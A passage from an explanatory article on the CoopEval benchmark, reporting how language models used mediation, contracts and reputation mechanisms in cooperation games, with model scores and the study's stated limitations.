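| Mediation | Players can let a mediator with a public plan choose for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | Players agree on payments that depend on their actions | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In *CoopEval*'s tests of mediation and contracts, each model proposed a plan, and the players voted on which to use. In its Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If a contract makes a lone defector transfer 2 to the other player, defecting against a cooperator yields only 1, and cooperating with a defector yields 2. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does, so neither player needs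 to predict the other.

*CoopEval* proves that all these mechanisms can support full cooperation in equilibrium, though its proof for the short record uses a weaker kind of equilibrium. The differences in score therefore come largely from how the models used the mechanisms. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that contracts and mediators are easier to understand than reputation systems, which require a player to interpret a partner's history and guess what it implies. This explanation fits the models' written reasoning, which mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58 per cent of decisions under reputation. Models even cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

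Contracts also didn't divide the gains equally. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. The paper describes Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts.

Tewolde warns against treating the scores as a general ranking of mechanisms, because the study tested only one or two versions of each. The experimenters also enforced every contract, whereas real-world agents may doubt that the other side will pay. In most of the games, the players agree on which outcome would be better for everyone, so the results are weak evidence about conflicts like the one over the pie. A closer test would make each model commit to a bargaining program before seeing the other's and impose a real loss if their demands conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans related tests of whether models recommend irreversible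 commitments without first considering safer ones.
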